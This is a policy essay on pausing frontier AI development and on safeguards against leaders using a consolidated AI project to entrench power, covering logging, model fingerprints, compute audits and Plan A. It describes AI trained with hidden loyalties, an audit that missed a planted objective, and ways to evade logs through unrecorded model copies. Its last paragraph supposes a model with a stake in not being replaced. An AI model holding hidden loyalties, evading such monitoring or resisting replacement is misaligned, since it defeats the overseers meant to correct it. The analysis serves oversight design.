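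A proposal in the same series would include the allies later. When AI crossed certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention to draft treaties. The talks would decide who could end the pause. A month is very short for such talks, given that Intelsat's permanent agreements took four years from the start of negotiations. If the talks failed, the United States could resume training on the 31st day, and delegates who knew this would have little power to refuse American terms.

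The risk of leaks is harder to address, because each additional government adds staff, offices and networks that spies can target. MacAskill would rely on very strong security, splitting the model weights, and a small founding group, five of whose members already share secrets with each other. Bostrom worries that spying would be hard to prevent in an AI project modeled on CERN, because its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection. Even Intelsat had trouble obtaining technical information about military satellites because of US export rules.

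A hold would make this problem worse. An ally cannot judge from a two-page summary whether a restart is safe, but a full safety case might describe the model's design, its dangerous skills and the weak points in its safeguards. If the United States withheld those details, the allies would have to rely on its judgment when they voted. As a compromise, a few cleared experts from each founding state could read the evidence at a secure site and report only their conclusions. The Quebec Agreement had a similar rule, which let members of the Combined Policy Committee and their immediate technical advisers exchange information freely about every part of the project.

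The founding group also leaves out most of the people a restart could harm, since the nine founders have roughly 9 percent of the world's population. India has more people than all nine combined, but under MacAskill's formula it would receive about 1 percent of the equity if every other country were in good standing. It might not get a seat on the project's board, because he reserves seats for countries with more than 1 percent of the investment and India would have been given its equity without investing. New Zealand might not get a seat either, despite being a founder. If the eight allies divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, its share would be about a fifth of 1 percent.

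MacAskill calls this membership unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks it may be the only version the United States would accept. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar give reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies, which they also value as a check on dictatorship. They argue that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people brings in far more moral views than moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion. They prefer weighted votes because under one country, one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

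The argument about moral views is stronger for decisions about how to use AGI than for decisions about a restart. An Indian and a German might have similar values and still disagree about a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, because the German's government would share in the profits and have a vote. A project could give outsiders some protection without a veto, for example by publishing its limit on acceptable risk and letting experts from non-member states comment on a summary of the safety case before any restart.

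MacAskill calls such a project only tentatively desirable. He worries that it would be an unusual form of government, make worse decisions and concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated private companies. He has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, and now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have fairly modest effects and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right about both, the case for a hold is weaker too. He published the plan anyway so that a developed version would exist if a sudden event made governments want one.

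## Keeping leaders from using a hold to stay in power

If a crisis pushed governments into creating a single AI project, a few leaders would control the strongest models in the country, and a hold could keep them in control by stopping anyone else from catching up. The danger is entrenchment, in which leaders use their office, or AI that only they can use, to make themselves hard to remove. This could happen without a plan if, for example, a president ordered a hold because engineers were alarmed and realized months later that the hold was also a way to stay in power.

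### How a hold could help the people in charge

A consolidated project is, by definition, one where the law would bar everyone outside the project from training frontier models. Today competitors can catch up with a company that takes the lead, but during a hold the project would keep its lead over everyone else in the country without doing any further training.

During a hold, people inside the project would keep using models that nobody else had. This already happens for short periods. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that Anthropic developed one version of Claude between January and March 2024 and released it in June. The US government also gets 30 days of early access to new models. A hold could extend such a head start to a year or more.

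Secrecy would hide how insiders used the models. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping records of what officials ask their models to do. Much military and intelligence work is also classified, and legislators often lack the access or the staff to follow it.

The claim that leaders could then turn their access into political power rests mostly on argument. A leader could use the models to plan campaigns, find gaps in election law or search opponents' finances for possible offenses. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with scenarios rather than past cases, and those scenarios involve AI that outperforms the best human experts. Models held at an intermediate level of capability would give a smaller advantage, but nobody knows how much smaller.

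The people who benefit from the hold might also decide when it ends. The evidence for this is that US presidents have routinely renewed the national emergency over Iran, although that does not show that any of them did so to stay in office.

Leaders could also restart scaling in secret while the ban still applied to everyone else. This claim too rests on argument, but the leaders could gain a lot. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that, once AI could do all AI research by itself, there would be a 40 percent chance of better software alone bringing three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. On that estimate, a four-month secret restart could give a few people models years ahead of those everyone else believed were the best.

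### Loyal AI and exclusive access

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. An AI system in their place might obey. Davidson and colleagues build their analysis on this difference and describe three dangers: AI that openly serves an office-holder, AI with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to very capable AI.

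AI systems could become openly loyal to a head of state through legal means. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it prioritize presidential directives, with minimal legal checks. In another, a military hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict. A better rule is hard to write because heads of state have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law is.

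AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for one person. A project leader could have one generation of models build that loyalty into the next, until it reached the models the army used. In 2025 it would have been very difficult to do this secretly to a prominent model, but it would become easier once AI did most of the development work. Davidson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams that could see the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

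A hold would interrupt this chain without breaking it. The project would not be training a new generation, but alignment researchers routinely retrain existing models, which the project might use to build their successors after a restart. Auditors should therefore look for hidden loyalties during the hold, when they have time to study a fixed set of models.

Exclusive access to the strongest models could help a leader stay in power even if no AI served in the army or the civil service. A president could demand unmonitored use by citing national security, and a chief executive could say that it saved time. As AI took over research, fewer employees would need the strongest models, so fewer people would know what those models could do. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a model that matched a human expert.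 A leader with sole use of even a small share of those copies could ask them how to make other AI systems loyal to that leader.

A leader could use a hold to stay in power without a coup in the usual sense. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. Elected leaders have more often weakened the checks on their power step by step, as happened in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. AI could help them do this because governments have many legal powers they rarely use for lack of staff. A tax agency that can now examine only a few thousand people closely could use AI to examine every donor to the opposition.

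One hypothetical scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* begins when a head of state, citing national security, consolidates all frontier AI development into a single project under a new agency. Only he can use its models for political strategy and legal analysis. His party wins by landslides, prosecutors selectively pursue his opponents, and he blames a foreign power for a cyberattack that he ordered. He uses the attack to claim emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

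### Why a single project raises the risk

If there were only a single project, outsiders would have no rival company's AI to check its models. The project would also know far more than anyone else about how to plant a hidden loyalty in a model and how to find one. It would have to audit itself, perhaps with AI auditors that had the same hidden loyalty as the models they were checking.

Davidson and colleagues argue that a single project would also make exclusive access more likely, because a project without competitors has less reason to offer its best models to customers. And if every ministry and branch of the armed forces depended on one supplier, a single flaw or hidden loyalty would affect all of them at once. A single project would probably make open loyalty more likely too, although Davidson and colleagues do not make this claim. A president who wanted obedient AI would need to persuade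 only one supplier, whose head the president might have appointed.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could also reduce racing, invest more in safety and protect models better from theft. They conclude that governments should avoid centralizing development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and that any centralized project needs special protection against a takeover.

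### Could a determined leader remove the safeguards?

Their main safeguards for a centralized project appear below. The ways around them and the obstacles are judgments about how each safeguard would work in the United States.

| Safeguard | How a leader might get around it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied governments | Classify the evidence, answer late, or stop sharing information with allies | A president cannot dismiss judges or members of Congress |
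| Written rules that AI must follow the law and must not serve a person's or party's political gain | Rewrite the rules, or order a version of the model that ignores them | Only Congress can change rules written into a statute |
| Access to the strongest models for several outside groups | Close their accounts and blame a leak | The users would notice the same day |
| Approval of top appointments by the legislature | Leave the posts to acting officials | A statute can forbid acting officials in these posts |
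| Licenses for several companies to sell access to the project's models | Cancel the licenses | The companies would lose money and could sue |

Davidson and colleagues also suggest that the legislature approve dismissals from top posts. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot require such approval for officials who exercise executive power.

They concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections while trying to seize power, but still expect the protections to reduce the risk. A government cannot change a company's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing access to information or a say in decisions. Safeguards that take little time and money are harder to attack as wasteful. Many leaders may also be opportunists who would never plan a takeover but might attempt one if it were easy. Nobody knows who will hold power in ten years,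 so even strong leaders have reason to support limits now.

The argument about terms of service is weaker for a consolidated project than for today's industry. A company working under contract can refuse a change to the terms, but if a state agency does the work, the government writes the terms for itself. This is a reason to prefer a contractor, as Davidson and colleagues do, although a company with only one customer may rarely refuse that customer.

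The argument about opportunists is stronger. A leader who already has sole use of the models only has to type a question, while one who must first close accounts, replace officials and defy a court has to make several deliberate, visible choices, each of which gives other people time to react.

Legislators should adopt the safeguards before any hold begins, because that is mainly when uncertainty about who will govern next encourages leaders to accept limits. A president who is sure of winning the next election has less to fear from a successor with the same powers. Forethought expects that officials would design a government project during a crisis and copy whatever plan was available, so it wants someone to write a plan now that includes mandatory outside audits, guaranteed access and expiry dates. It also suggests putting rules on government AI in the annual US defense and intelligence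 bills, which Congress has to pass. *Liberty by Design Up to Speed Version* recommends assuming that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and designing rules that would survive that person's time in office.

### Rules for using the held models

Most of these safeguards concern AI in general, but some are easier to apply during a hold, because the set of models changes slowly and everyone knows which ones matter.

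The first requirement is a complete log of what people do with the held models. Forethought proposes that the law treat logs of government AI use as federal records, and that suspicious activity automatically trigger a warning to a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves secret wiretaps. The Government Accountability Office could audit the classified uses. Each entry should record the user, the task, the model and the computing time, so that auditors can compare the task with the user's official duties.

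Auditors could not read every session. If they read a random 1 percent of sessions and officials had misused a model in 200, the sample would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one of those 200. With 20 improper sessions, the chance falls to 18 percent. Automatic screening would help, but Davidson and colleagues warn that some misuse shows up only across many sessions. For example, 50 requests for summaries of county election rules could each look harmless unless someone read them together.

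Logs also don't help if a leader runs an unrecorded copy of the model somewhere else. Two checks would make that harder. On the first day of the hold, the project could calculate a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and deposit it with Congress and the courts. Researchers would register each retrained version, so auditors could spot an unregistered one. The project could also account for all its computing time. If meters showed that the data centers used 100 million chip-hours in a month and the logs covered only 85 million, auditors would ask about the missing 15 million, which might also be the first sign of a secret restart.

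Opposition members and auditors should be able to use the same models as the government. Davidson and colleagues would share AI that is good at strategy with representatives of all political parties, even when it is too disruptive to release to the public. They would share AI that can design weapons less widely, and would give AI that can hack first to the people who protect critical systems.

Access to a model is equal only if computing time is equal too. When OpenAI let its o1 model use more computation on each problem, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. An opposition leader with an ordinary account would be at a similar disadvantage against a president who could run the same model for a thousand times as long.

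Wider access makes it more likely that someone will leak what the models can do or use them for a campaign. The rules could forbid all partisan use, but this would favor whoever is in office. A president can ask how voters would react to a tax cut and call it policy work, while an opponent asking the same question is plainly campaigning. Giving each party the same amount of computing time for political questions would be fairer, though many people would dislike the state supplying it.

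The people who decide on a hold should not also control the use of the models, so that they have nothing to gain from a longer hold. Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board could judge a restart without using the models for its members' own purposes. Its staff would still need the models to check safety cases, but that use could be recorded in the same log. The president could ask for a hold, but an official not chosen by the president alone would allocate the computing time.

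Nobody who benefits from a hold should be able to renew it alone. But if renewal required the opposition's consent, the opposition could force an unsafe restart by refusing. The solution is to let only the president's staff's exclusive access to the models expire. If the two sides had not agreed by a fixed date, training would stay on hold, and cleared users from both parties and the audit offices would get the same access as the president's staff. A deadlock would then take an advantage away from the incumbent without forcing an unsafe restart.

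### A president who wants the hold extended past an election

In an invented case, a US president is running for a second term in an early November election. The project has been on hold since April, and the hold is up for renewal on October 1. The president asks for six more months. Most of the technical staff agree, because they have found signs of deception in the strongest model and have not yet explained them. The opposing candidate has promised to open the project's models to universities and state governments.

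The extension would preserve the president's sole use of the models during the campaign and, if the president lost, for about 11 more weeks until the winner took office. It would not lengthen the president's term, which ends on January 20 regardless, and only Congress can move the election date.

Suppose the president can renew the hold by signing an order, and a White House office divides up the computing time. The project can run 5 million copies of its best model at once, and the office takes 100,000 of them (2 percent) for "resilience planning." Staff use them to test speeches on simulated voters, find errors in voter registrations and draft investigations of opposition donors. They can describe each task as government business. The other candidate's staff use last year's public models. The president wins narrowly, and nobody outside the White House can tell whether the models made the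 difference.

Now suppose the safeguards are in place. The board considers only the safety evidence and votes against a restart, so the hold continues. A committee with equal numbers from each party must separately approve the list of people who may use the models. The committee deadlocks, and on October 1 both campaigns receive the same access and computing time. In mid-October, a screening program flags 300 sessions in which a budget office asked for turnout forecasts by county. The committee, the Government Accountability Office and the White House all receive the warning at the same time. The president can dismiss the officials involved but cannot recall the records, and voters have three weeks to consider them.

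Training stays on hold under both sets of rules, as the technical staff wanted. A president who asked for the extension for safety reasons loses little by sharing the models, but one who wanted the advantage would have little reason left to ask for it.

The stronger rules could still fail. The president might cut off the opposition's access after a real or invented leak, and a court might not restore it until after the election. A president whose party controlled Congress could change the statute in the summer. Unlogged use would also still be possible, particularly if a military site had its own copy of the weights. And an incumbent might prefer to end a hold before the vote to announce a popular breakthrough. The board could block that by refusing, if the president could not replace its members in time.

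### Plan A

Another way to prevent entrenchment is to stop AI development at a chosen capability level without merging the developers. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. The United States and China would agree to track nearly all AI chips and inspect each other's data centers. Existing companies would keep training models under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use models at that level for alignment research.

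The plan would create no global regulator. Each state would regulate its own companies, and every other state could see the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the main aim is to avoid a monopoly, so that several companies in several countries have AI of roughly equal strength. He added that this would not be enough, because a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still divide the power among themselves.

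The proposal would guard against this by publishing nearly all AI research. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of its supplements, would make public the code, the algorithms and a record of each training run, while the weights stayed in the data centers. Anyone could buy computing time there and study frontier models with the same access as a company's own researchers. If a president ordered a hidden loyalty built into a model, journalists, academics and competitors could find evidence of it, unless the American and Chinese governments cooperated to conceal it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that publication would also make it easier for new companies to enter the market, because they could buy chips and use the published methods to train frontier models.

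Publishing research would also help secret projects. The supplement's rough guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to them under its preferred rules, compared with about 14 percent if researchers worked in sealed sites. It accepts this leakage because it ranks bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects. It also predicts that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would object, and it acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research whose results could embarrass them.

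A consolidated project built partly for secrecy could hardly publish everything, but it could adopt the supplement's middle option, in which outside auditors work inside the secure site and publish redacted reports. Auditors can share the government's blind spots, though. In the supplement's example, companies train a political bias into their models, and the government auditors either support the same party or are too busy to notice. Kokotajlo would still be very happy with independent auditors if full publication proved impossible.

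Plan A would make exclusive access much harder to keep than a national project would, since both countries' companies would sell their models to the world. But Plan A is also less likely to happen than a national project. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at between 5 and 20 percent. Even if they did, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

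### Who would decide under Plan A

The plan gives few details about how governments would settle a dispute over the pause. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, quotes an episode in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators approve the method, but American regulators object. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other by telephone until both agree to a ban. Under the general rule, a practice ends when a "majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe.

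According to the critique, a treaty should replace this kind of contest with a procedure, and without one there is no reason to expect wise decisions. On this view, governments would also hesitate to sign, because each could cripple the other's data centers and neither would know how disputes would end. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. He said that published research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present even if states muddled through the rest. Even if he is right, Plan A remains weakest on the decision to restart.

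According to the same critique, the plan would create a surveillance risk because governments could inspect nearly all use of AI at a time when businesses and politicians relied on it for almost everything. Companies could promise full privacy for only 100,000 advanced chips' worth of computing, one-millionth of the 100 billion under full record-keeping. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that governments would have greater opportunities for abuse in a secret race.

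A commenter on the critique objected more broadly that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is a similar plan that gives more power to the people carrying it out, and that they have every reason to choose that one. Two governments could keep Plan A's inspections and drop its privacy rules. With a hold in a single project, a leader could similarly keep the ban on rivals and drop the shared access. In an interview, Kokotajlo said he did not think public scrutiny was enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. He would add a public dividend paid from AI's profits, honest AI advisers for voters, and limits on AI built to persuade.

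Tom Davidson, the first author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, has criticized Plan A on different grounds. According to Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Davidson worries about "dry tinder," the computing power that would pile up while AI research was slow. If the agreement failed, developers could use all of it to race ahead. Kokotajlo accepts that they might then have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before the deal. He proposes destroying the chips added since the deal, either with kill switches or by placing them at sites that a rival could attack without starting a war. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive.

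A single project that kept buying chips during a hold would also be able to scale faster after a restart. A leader who restarted in secret after two years would have more chips than when the hold began, and no rival government could switch them off. Limiting chip purchases during a hold would reduce the temptation to restart in secret, but it would also hinder alignment research somewhat.

### Giving AI the final say

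Plan A's last step goes much further than any safeguard on a president. Around 2040, once people were very sure that the AI was aligned, they would give it what Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, says presidents and party leaders would still make everyday policy. The AI would control a few ultimate powers, such as nuclear weapons, and would refuse to go along with a coup or an order to launch for no reason. He argues that by then the remaining dangers would come from people.

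To prevent entrenchment, the transfer would rely on an AI instead of soldiers to refuse unlawful orders. This would work only if nobody had given the AI a hidden loyalty. If someone had, the transfer would make that person's rule close to permanent. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of a successful coup could use AI to stay in power indefinitely. Alexander expects each country either to give its AI the country's own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. A government that had already entrenched itself before the transfer could make its own survival one of those values.

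People who broadly support the plan disagree about this step. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* observes that the scenario's tone suggests a happy outcome, but that the authors seem careful not to call the transfer wise. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower one, and Mowshowitz says that he and the authors would too. Nate Soares doubts that people would ever be right to feel so sure. He expects researchers who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and go ahead. Kokotajlo replies to such doubts that the plan does not require a transfer, and that governments could extend the pause as long as the problem remained unsolved.

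After the transfer, humans would also follow the held models' judgment about when to restart scaling and build their successors. In the scenario, AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly soon after the transfer, but Alexander says that this is only for the sake of the story, and that if the AI advised waiting until 2100, people should wait. A model whose goal was to be replaced by a system like itself, or not to be replaced at all, would have at least as large a stake in that decision as any president.
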